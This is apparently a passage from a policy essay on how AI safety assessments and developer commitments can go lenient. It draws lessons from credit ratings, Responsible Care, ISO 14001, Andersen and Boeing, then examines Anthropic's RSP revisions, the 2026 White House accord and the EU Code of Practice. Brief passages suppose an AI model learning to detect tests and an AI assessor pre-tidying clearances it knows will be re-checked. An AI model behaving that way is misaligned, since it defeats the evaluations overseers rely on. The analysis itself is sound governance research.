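The evidence on competition between rating agencies is more disputed. A third agency, Fitch, issued less than a tenth of the ratings in the median industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Becker and Milbourn used differences in Fitch's growth across industries to study how S&P and Moody's responded, with data from 1995 to 2006. Where Fitch gained 14 percentage points of the market, the ratings of about one company in five rose by one step (for example, from A− to A). When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself and allowed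 for changes in its finances, the figure was one in nine and only weakly significant.

The ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. In one calculation, when Fitch's share was low, companies rated "speculative" were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated "investment grade", the safer category, but only 2.2 times as likely when its share was high. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced what the older agencies could expect to earn from a good reputation. They doubt that issuers were shopping for ratings, because S&P and Moody's rate nearly all public corporate bonds in the United States whether or not the issuer pays.

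However, Fitch did not expand at random, so something else about the industries where it grew could have pushed ratings up. Becker and Milbourn tested several such explanations and rejected them. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) used stricter controls for unobserved differences between industries and found no link between Fitch's share and inflated ratings. For government ratings, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that, between 2000 and 2016, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a fourth agency, DBRS, did.

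Becker and Milbourn cite research showing that competition had positive effects among stock analysts, and that a second agency improved the ratings of insurers. Investors who use stock analysts' recommendations pay for them indirectly and can soon see whether a short-term forecast was right. Companies, by contrast, pay for their own bond ratings, and a bond may take ten or twenty years to mature. AI assessment is closer to bond rating in both respects. If developers keep choosing their assessors, having more assessors could therefore make verdicts more lenient, though the car tests are better evidence for this than the bond ratings.

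### Voluntary standards with and without an outside check

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public opinion turned against the whole chemical industry. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Members had to keep reducing waste, but the practices didn't specify by how much. Each company graded its own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

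*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, reduced pollution. It used the reports of toxic chemical releases that American plants must file with the government, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The study weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size in the same line of business. Companies that joined the program were dirtier than their peers to begin with, and then improved more slowly than companies that stayed out.

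The data show no sign that the programme sped up improvement and only weak evidence that it slowed it. The finding that members improved more slowly lost statistical significance when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself, partly because few companies joined or left after the start. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look more polluting. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could truthfully have advertised a large improvement. Only a comparison with non-members would have shown that the programme probably had little to do with it.

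Studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management published in 1996, give more favourable results. A plant that adopts it must review its environmental practices, write a plan and make named people responsible for it. Like Responsible Care, the standard sets no limit on pollution. A company may declare its own compliance, but the organization behind the standard strongly encourages outside audits and certification. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) studied about 3,700 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act and concluded that joining ISO 14001 reduced the time they spent in breach of government rules. Their *Covenants with weak swords* covered over 3,000 facilities and found that certified ones cut their emissions more than others did.

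The outside audit may be one reason for the difference. Potoski and Prakash suggest that audits deter deliberate shirking, while the management system catches breaches that come from ignorance or neglect. They describe this as conjecture, since they mainly compared plants that joined with those that did not.

The companies that joined each program may also have differed. Responsible Care came with membership of the trade association, and heavily polluting companies had much to gain from the association's good name. Setting up an ISO 14001 system and having it audited cost between $25,000 and over $100,000 per plant, which would put off a company that only wanted an inexpensive way to improve its reputation. Potoski and Prakash tried to correct for this self-selection, but no statistical method can do so with certainty. They also measured compliance with laws that a regulator already enforced,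 so a plant that discovered a breach had a strong reason to fix it. The wider research is divided, and *Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements* (2020) lists several studies that are less optimistic about such systems.

The American nuclear industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, has a reputation for success, which King and Lenox attribute partly to the backing of a government regulator. By the time they wrote, the institute had twice shown its assessment of a member to the regulator, which then did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and regulation limited competition between them. AI also has few companies, but regulation doesn't limit their competition in the same way.

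By 2002 the industry had replaced Responsible Care's old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later argued, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and need a clear and impartial way to judge compliance. An AI developer's certificate for good management would meet at most the second condition, and would give little evidence of whether a particular model is safe.

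### Andersen and Boeing

Statistical studies mostly pick up small, frequent leniency. Two famous failures show how it can end in disaster, and what lawmakers did about it.

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after using partnerships run by its finance chief to hide debts and losses. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other services. The Powers report (2002), by a special committee of Enron's board, found that Andersen had charged $5.7 million for advice on some of the partnership deals.

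DeAngelo's theory would have predicted better behaviour from Andersen, a huge firm that had thousands of other clients to lose and earned less than 1% of its revenue from Enron. But the Houston partners who ran the audit depended on Enron far more than the firm as a whole did. When the scandal broke, Andersen suffered the severe reputational penalty that the theory relies on. Clients left within months, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. By the time the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, almost nothing was left of the firm.

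Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, required the lead partner on an audit to change every five years, and created a public board to inspect audit firms. It also gave a committee of independent directors the power to hire the auditor, though the audited company still pays the fees.

The reform partly worked because inspectors made failures visible. For 2023, they reported that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits inspected. The board tends to pick risky audits, so the share among all audits is probably lower. But the re-checks also tempted auditors to cheat. In 2019, the audit firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty after some of its staff obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect and improved the paperwork in advance.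 An AI assessor that knew which of its clearances someone would re-test could do the same.

The US Federal Aviation Administration lets aircraft makers such as Boeing appoint their own employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, a US House of Representatives committee investigated. Its final report (2020) described cases in which these employees knew of important problems that the regulator did not hear about. The employees had about as much access as an assessor can have, so the failure was more in reporting problems than in finding them. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

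A law passed in December 2020 required the regulator to approve each of these employees and prohibited managers from interfering with their work. It also set up a group of experts, which reported in February 2024 that Boeing's changes had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, because the company could still use pay and layoffs to retaliate. In January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight. The cause was a manufacturing fault, so the accident provides little evidence of whether the certification reform worked. For embedded evaluators at AI companies, the Boeing case suggests that it matters who sets their pay and whether they can report to someone outside without permission.

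### What carries over to AI

The incentive to win repeat business also applies to AI assessors, and is probably stronger for them. A garage that fails a car risks losing one customer among thousands, and a rating agency has many issuers, but an AI assessor may depend on two or three leading developers for much of its work. Many AI assessors are also new, and in New York, new garages became lenient fastest when they had competitors.

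Factory audits have the support of buyers, which AI assessment mostly lacks. The brands that buy from a factory are not audited themselves, can take their orders elsewhere, and risk their reputations if a supplier has a disaster. After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,100 workers, many global retailers signed a legally binding agreement to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on safer factories. Governments and large companies that buy AI services could play a similar role, but the protection they asked for would go mostly to other people.

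A larger difference is that AI assessors have no agreed measure of danger comparable to a car's legal emissions limit or the factory auditors' common list of violations. Even an agreed measure can fail if the product can detect the test. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* explains that Volkswagen installed devices that detected when a car was in a laboratory and changed how it ran, and that data from cars on the road were far more reliable than laboratory data. Volkswagen built this behaviour in deliberately, but an AI model may learn to detect tests without anyone intending it.

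AI also has few past failures to learn from. Becker and Milbourn could test the quality of ratings because about 1% of the companies in their sample defaulted within three years. If assessors cleared 50 AI models a year, for example, and one in a thousand of these caused a disaster, the first disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. Assessors could become much more lenient in the meantime without any change in the accident record. No one could yet repeat King and Lenox's study for AI either, because it relied on a law that made every large plant report the same figures in the same way.

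Audits are easier to check afterwards in AI than in these other industries, because a developer can store an exact copy of a model and a second team can test it years later with better methods. A factory changes from day to day, so nobody can go back and inspect it as it was on the day of the audit. If developers had to keep the versions that assessors cleared and make them available for re-testing, the public could learn which assessors had missed dangerous capabilities without waiting for a disaster.

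## What AI developers promised in writing and how they revised it

Anyone can compare successive versions of a company's safety framework to see which parts of a promise the company gave up and how close it was to having to keep them. AI assessors' verdicts are harder to check because there is not yet a long record of accidents to compare them with. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest revision history. It was the first policy of its kind when Anthropic published it in September 2023, and its ninth version took effect on July 8, 2026.

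### Anthropic's policy before the rewrite

The original policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that gained certain dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help make biological weapons, needed the next level's stricter safeguards, and Anthropic would pause until they were in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the 2023 policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

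From the start, Anthropic had ways to loosen its promise. Its board could change the text after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The first version also let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were building AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. A footnote in the 2024 version allowed a broader exception. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, since its models would then add little to the total risk.

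| Version | Date | Main changes | Anthropic's freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Longer gaps between rounds of testing; argued judgements instead of fixed tests; a new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Mostly more |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance; a new threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Mixed |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders left out of the ASL-3 security standard | More |
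| 3.0 | February 2026 | No more unilateral promise to hold back; new risk reports and outside reviews | More over releases, less over disclosure |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | A clearer AI research threshold; an explicit freedom to pause | Little change |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Power for the trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Less |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | A rewritten threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Unclear |
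| 3.4 | July 2026 | Another change to the AI research threshold; full risk reports for fewer staff; a duty to disclose redactions | Mixed |

When it published version 2.0, Anthropic also admitted four lapses in the policy's first year, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its page of policy updates. One round of tests finished three days late. Testers also replaced a test named in the policy, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one area did not design their tests to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed little risk, and it deserves credit for disclosing them voluntarily. But in three of the four cases the remedy included a change to the policy, such as lengthening the testing interval from three months to six. A company that checks its own compliance can respond to a lapse by changing its rules instead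 of its conduct.

Anthropic changed several rules just before they would have started to constrain it. Version 2.1 dropped the promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Six weeks later, version 2.2 narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing model weights, and Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time the same month. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic reported that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached the AI research threshold, and that ruling it out took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the whole scheme.

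Kydland and Prescott's theory predicts this pattern for a promise that the promiser can amend at will. However, a company also learns most about a threshold when its models get close to it, so changes based on what it learned would come at the same time. The direction of the changes helps a little more in telling the two explanations apart. Anthropic added new thresholds in 2024 and 2025, but its changes to existing requirements mostly loosened them, and one would expect a company that was learning to find some rules too lax. A notice period would also help, because a company that had learned a rule was flawed would still want to change it after releasing its next model under that rule.

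Anthropic seems to have rarely read its policy leniently. When it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it adopted the stronger safeguards, and it wrote sabotage risk reports for models that it believed were still below the threshold. This is roughly what one would expect if amending the policy is the easiest way to avoid a commitment, because a company that can change an inconvenient rule has little need to misread it.

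### What version 3.0 removed

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other companies did. It withdrew that promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

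Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons when it announced the change. The first was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the question either, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends. The second reason was that the US government had done little about AI safety and now cared more about competitiveness. The third was that the highest safety levels might be impossible for one company to reach. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which had judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

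The new policy lists what Anthropic plans to do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference between the two lists shows how much Anthropic no longer promises. For AI that can automate AI research, the industry list calls for a strong argument that neither malicious employees nor even a top-tier state could use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own list for such models consists of security research, detailed logs of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and published reports. That list ends with the admission that the company cannot guarantee on its own that AI this advanced will be safe.

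Anthropic also replaced some requirements with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that it grades itself on and does not consider hard commitments. It has met some of them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), by October it had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, nearly three months ahead of schedule. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, welcomed the added transparency but pointed out that the roadmap and the risk reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

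The policy leaves Anthropic free to stop or continue developing a dangerous model if a competitor has already released a comparable one. Some news coverage instead described the change as a new rule. *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, in The Indian Express, reported that Anthropic would not stop in that case. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company may pause whenever it thinks fit, which it could also do without a policy.

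### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations. Both involve what it calls highly capable models, which are those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then wait until its own protections are, as far as it can tell, at least as good as theirs.

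If Anthropic and three rivals are within a few months of each other and one rival has poor safeguards, Anthropic doesn't have to delay, because it has no clear lead and not every competitor is careful. This case isn't rare, since it resembles the one Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy. The burden of proof also favours release. Anthropic must delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it concedes that it often won't know enough to tell whether either condition for delay holds. It is therefore free to go ahead when it knows little about a rival's safeguards. If it instead had to wait unless it could show that a rival was reckless, it would have a reason to investigate those safeguards.

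OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closer to that opposite rule. The April 2025 version keeps OpenAI's requirements in place unless the company can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own safeguards, but only if it judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change publicly and stays more protective than the other developer. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions, but outsiders could dispute the public announcement.

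The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used much looser wording. It presented its protective measures as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers did something similar. Google has since revised the framework, so this wording may not reflect what it promises now. Still, about a year before Anthropic rewrote its policy, two of its main competitors had made their promises depend on what rivals did. Conditional promises like these can work in Han and colleagues' model, but in that model each team can see whether the other has cheated.

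OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can each change their frameworks without an outsider's consent. OpenAI uses outside testers at its own discretion, and Google's February 2025 text did not require an outside assessment before a release. Anthropic goes further by specifying in writing when it must seek an outside review.

### Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a risk report needs an outside review if it covers a highly capable model and its public version is so heavily redacted that readers could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable. A report counts as heavily redacted if the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust says so. Anthropic could avoid a mandatory review by publishing nearly everything, but this would do little harm because anyone could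 then check its reasoning. Since version 3.2, the trust has also been able to demand a review of any risk report, in public or in private.

Anthropic has repeatedly reworded its definition of a highly capable model, which also determines when its promises about competitors apply. In version 3.0, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not a doubling of researchers' productivity, which would be a lower bar. In version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress, AI is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Doubling the rate is a steep requirement.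 If better algorithms and more computing power normally make training nine times as effective over some period, a doubled rate would make it 81 times as effective over the same period.

Version 3.4 also settled a case that the earlier wording had left open. Suppose AI tools make research three times as fast as it would be without them, but computing power grows more slowly than before, so the overall pace of progress stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold for faster progress, since the trend might continue without accelerating. Even if Anthropic is right about the trend, AI could then be doing much of its research while the company had no duty to get an outside review of the risks, unless the trust asked for one.

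Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Before version 3.3, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help threat actors, such as an expert-backed team, make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Now the weapons need only be as destructive as COVID-19, but the model must be able to replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. It is hard to say whether the new threshold is easier to reach. To judge whether Anthropic kept its word about such weapons, an outsider would first have to check which definition applied on which day. This is possible because Anthropic logs every change, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on policy changes since the previous report.

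Anthropic chooses the reviewers. Version 3.0 of its policy only required it to consult the board and the trust, but since version 3.2 it has needed the trust's approval. This makes it harder for Anthropic to shop for a lenient reviewer, although the trust can only reject Anthropic's candidates and is part of the company's governance. The policy also rules out reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. That restriction is sensible, but it could disqualify some of the specialists who know most about testing AI models.

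Two changes in version 3.4 reduced the number of people who see a whole report. Anthropic may now divide a report among several reviewers, as long as somebody reads each part. A safety argument often depends on how the parts fit together, so every reviewer could miss a weak connection between two sections. Anthropic had also promised to show the full report to all staff with regular clearance, but now it must show it to at least 200 employees. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information, which are reasonable grounds for secrecy. But it had also relied on employees to object if the public version was misleading, and fewer employees can now compare that version with the full report.

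No outside reviewer can block a release. Reviewers comment on a report's evidence, reasoning and redactions, and may recommend ways to reduce the risk. But Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report, and any release plans that follow from it, before the reviewers receive it. The policy does not oblige the company to reconsider, even if every reviewer disagrees. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and the trust see a report, which would give reviewers more influence but still no veto. About once a year, another outside firm checks whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

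### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Karnofsky pushed for the 2026 rewrite and defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that the old commitments had distorted Anthropic's safety work and that the policy had always been open to revision. The policy's history gives some support to the first point. By 2024, Anthropic had found that a three-month testing cycle pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. A rule that nobody could satisfy, such as one requiring security against the most capable states, might also use up effort that would do more good elsewhere.

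Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on. He thanked the company for admitting in advance that it would not keep the promises. But he thought Anthropic still had to accept the consequences, and that the episode would make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another.

Anthropic benefited from the impression that it would keep its rules, so Karnofsky's correct point that it had the power to change the policy doesn't answer the complaint about reliance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many of the company's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. Anthropic also counts it as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months of its first one. It has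 kept these benefits after dropping the commitment that helped to produce them, as the theory of time inconsistency would predict for period 2.

GovAI concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it won't follow, though it worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That conclusion seems fair, since outsiders who know a promise is gone can at least look for protection elsewhere. In a second post on the new policy, Mowshowitz advised readers to treat it as a plan of action, not a set of commitments. This is sound advice about release decisions but goes a little too far for the rest of the policy. For example, anyone can check whether Anthropic has published a risk report in the past six months, so breaking that promise would at least be visible.

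### From the 2023 commitments to the 2026 accord

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies also jointly made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which included testing their models before release and protecting model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) grades each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was 52%. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the companies scored zero.

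A zero here means that a company showed no public evidence of keeping the commitment. Some of the 11 may have had good security without disclosing it, especially since describing defences can help a thief. Either way, a promise that outsiders can't check does little to bind a company, which can break it without penalty. The commitments did not require companies to show how they had kept them, and Wang and colleagues recommended that future agreements require this.

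The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed in September 2026, does not appear to follow that advice. It is a single page. The companies agree to four layers of control, which Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* summarizes:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry;
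- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives the reports of the other layers.

The third layer appears to promise outside audits, but their scope is narrow. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so a developer whose controls were weak by design could pass, just as a heavily polluting plant can earn an ISO 14001 certificate. The signatories did not ask the auditor to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release.

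The accord also leaves open who chooses the auditor and how much access the auditor gets. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. The auditor reports to the board committee, which must ensure that the company fixes any problems. However, the accord sets no deadline for fixes, requires no delay in the meantime, does not oblige anyone to publish the findings and includes no penalties. Mascellino's (2026) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord adds no new regulatory requirements and that Trump described it as "morally binding".

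The accord partly specifies two of the five parts of a promise, measurement and judgement, but barely specifies the trigger, the consequence or amendment. Its best feature may be the board committee, because directors who receive a written warning from an outside auditor can't easily claim later that they didn't know. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and accepted that it may make sense to turn these steps into law. A legislature could build on that, but for now a signatory could hire a lenient auditor, ignore the report and still claim to have honoured most of the text.

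### What the revision cost

If amending its commitments was Anthropic's easiest way out of them, the consequences of its February rewrite matter. The most visible reaction came nine months later. On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), accusing the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*, critics also pointed to the dropped commitment to pause and accused Anthropic of trying to weaken AI bills in California and New York.

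More than 1,000 people signed, including Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel prize in economics for work on contracts, including those that cannot specify everything in advance. The signatories had very different motives. *'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) lists one of the best-known campaigners for faster AI development among them, and another signatory was a co-founder of xAI, a competitor. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of how many people the February revision in particular had angered.

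The next day Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering on record. It raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86*. The share price is weak evidence that breaking the promise did Anthropic no financial harm. Anthropic's shares did not trade publicly in February or on the eve of the statement, so nobody can compare their price before and after either event. The revision had also been public for nine months, so investors had plenty of time to take it into account.

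A deeper problem is that a share price measures what shareholders expect to earn. A company free to release more models may earn more, so weakening a promise could raise its share price even as it destroyed trust. Much of the added danger would also fall on outsiders, so the price would not reflect it.

The one clear case of shares moving on safety news is just as hard to interpret. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. Investors may value caution, but rumours all weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption could also have pushed up the price. The shares had also been volatile since the offering.

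If revising its policy hurt Anthropic, the harm may be easier to see among staff and researchers. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, and that a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day trading began. But these critics mainly complained that Anthropic was bringing self-improving AI closer, and they might have done so even if the company had kept its old policy.

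Some of the people best able to punish Anthropic also have reasons not to. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety argues that Anthropic's leaders are roughly the only source of money for AI safety organizations, and that this discourages them from criticizing the company. The center organized the campaign against Anthropic and may be exaggerating how few other funders there are. But Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so the public offering greatly increased the money a critic might hope to receive. If the experts hope for grants from the people they are judging, the audience cost that Lohmann describes is smaller.

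Criticism may have led Anthropic to make some concessions. Amodei says the November delay was proactive and was not prompted by any safety incident, so it's unclear how much the critics contributed. In the same essay he proposed a law that would require independent audits, evaluators with employee-like access, and a waiting period before a developer uses a much more powerful model to build the next one. Nolan puts the proposed wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Amodei calls the company's steps voluntary and hopes to formalize them over time. Until that happens, Anthropic can drop the waiting period without amending its policy.

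## Published standards for AI and whether a release can fail them

In February 2026, Anthropic was able to drop its promise to hold back dangerous models because it had written the promise itself. A developer that adopts someone else's standard can't change the text on its own, but the standard may still be too weak to stop a release.

Suppose a rule barred developers from releasing any model that, with its safeguards removed, completes more than 30 of 100 secret tasks in planning biology experiments. A model can fail this rule, but it can't fail one that only requires the company to have a process for assessing biological risk, since the process may be excellent and the model dangerous. The rule also needs a fixed method of measurement, or two honest assessors might score the same model at 25 and 35. Someone the developer doesn't control must write the rule, or the developer may raise the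 limit to 40 when its model scores 35. Finally, the rule needs a set procedure for revisions, because the tasks will soon go out of date and an author under pressure from a whole industry might loosen the limit while replacing them.

Even then, the standard only defines failure. A law, a contract or a customer has to attach a consequence to it.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers one way to comply, but companies may choose another (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted the Code's safety and security chapter, which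 they expected to cover only 5 to 15 companies. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

Under the Code, a company may release a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards, and reassess the risks. A model can fail this rule, but the chapter's text, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lets each company define and justify the risk tiers it uses to decide.

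The Code does limit this freedom. Companies must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over a model, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI therefore can't leave out manipulation, though it prefers to handle that risk mainly by monitoring after release. For each of the four risks, a company's tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached, so the company has to write down a threshold that its next model might cross. But it may express the risk itself purely in words, such as "moderate". It may also update its framework as it sees fit if it logs the change and sends the new text to the Commission's AI Office within five business days.

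The Code's definitions also give developers some collective influence over what it requires. Many of its rules call for methods that are at least "state of the art", so the rules can keep up with the field without being amended. But the Code defines best practice as what the developers of these models accept as best, and the state of the art as the research and technology beyond best practice. If all the developers are slow to adopt a costly test, each can more easily argue that the Code doesn't require it.

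The Code itself is harder to change. Its drafters asked the Commission to review the chapter at regular intervals, perhaps every two years, and to allow immediate emergency changes only in very rare cases. This is close to the slow amendment rule that Kydland and Prescott recommended, but it protects only the Code, not the limits each company sets under it.

### Outside evaluation under the Code

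A company must have qualified, independent outside evaluators test its model for systemic risks, with two exceptions. One is for a model that is about as safe as an earlier "reference" model, or safer. The new model must score no higher on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor differences, and the company must have no reason to expect a material increase in risk. The reference model need not have had an outside evaluation itself. A large advance in capability should not qualify, but the wording seems to let a company release a series of models, each slightly more capable than the last, and compare each with the one before.

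The other exception covers a company that searches early and still can't appoint a qualified evaluator. A public call open for 20 business days would count as such a search. The company may then go ahead, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Since few organisations can test the most capable models, this exception may matter more than the first.

Evaluators must not depend on the company for money, operations or management. The company still picks them, but it has to explain its choice to the AI Office. The company must also give them adequate access, computing power and time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, while SecureBio had four days with OpenAI's Astra model. But the 20 days are an example, so a shorter evaluation is not automatically a breach.

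Developers have less control over outside testing after release. Unless the model is as safe as a reference model, they must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. An evaluator can therefore publish a bad result without the developer's consent, although the public has the model by then.

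### How the AI Office can enforce it

The AI Office does not approve models in advance. A company must send its report on a model by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the Office believes the company is acting in good faith and has received an interim report from it. Since August 2, 2026, the Office has been able to enforce the Act. It can demand documents and access to models, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also order recalls and commission independent evaluations.

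A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined at most €600 million. The certainty of that fine would deter the company from an early release worth €500 million, but a 60% chance of it would not, because the expected cost would be only €360 million. A recall is the stronger threat because it would also take away future revenue from the model.

The Office will probably negotiate before it punishes anyone. The European Commission says the Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers in the year before its powers took effect, and an official told Tech Policy Press that the Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue". Such talks may fix a weak procedure quickly, but outsiders won't easily learn whether the company or the Office gave way. The Office would also have a difficult case against a company whose model had met the company's own criteria, because it would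 have to show that the criteria were inadequate or the assessment was poor. That is harder than showing that a score exceeded a legal limit.

### Certificates for companies and products

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, roles and procedures for handling AI. Experts from national standards bodies, business groups and elsewhere write ISO standards, so no single developer controls the text. The certificate applies to the organisation, so a model cannot fail the audit. A company can fail if, for instance, it cannot show that it followed its own procedures. But it could follow every procedure, conclude that a dangerous model was worth the risk, release it and keep its certificate.

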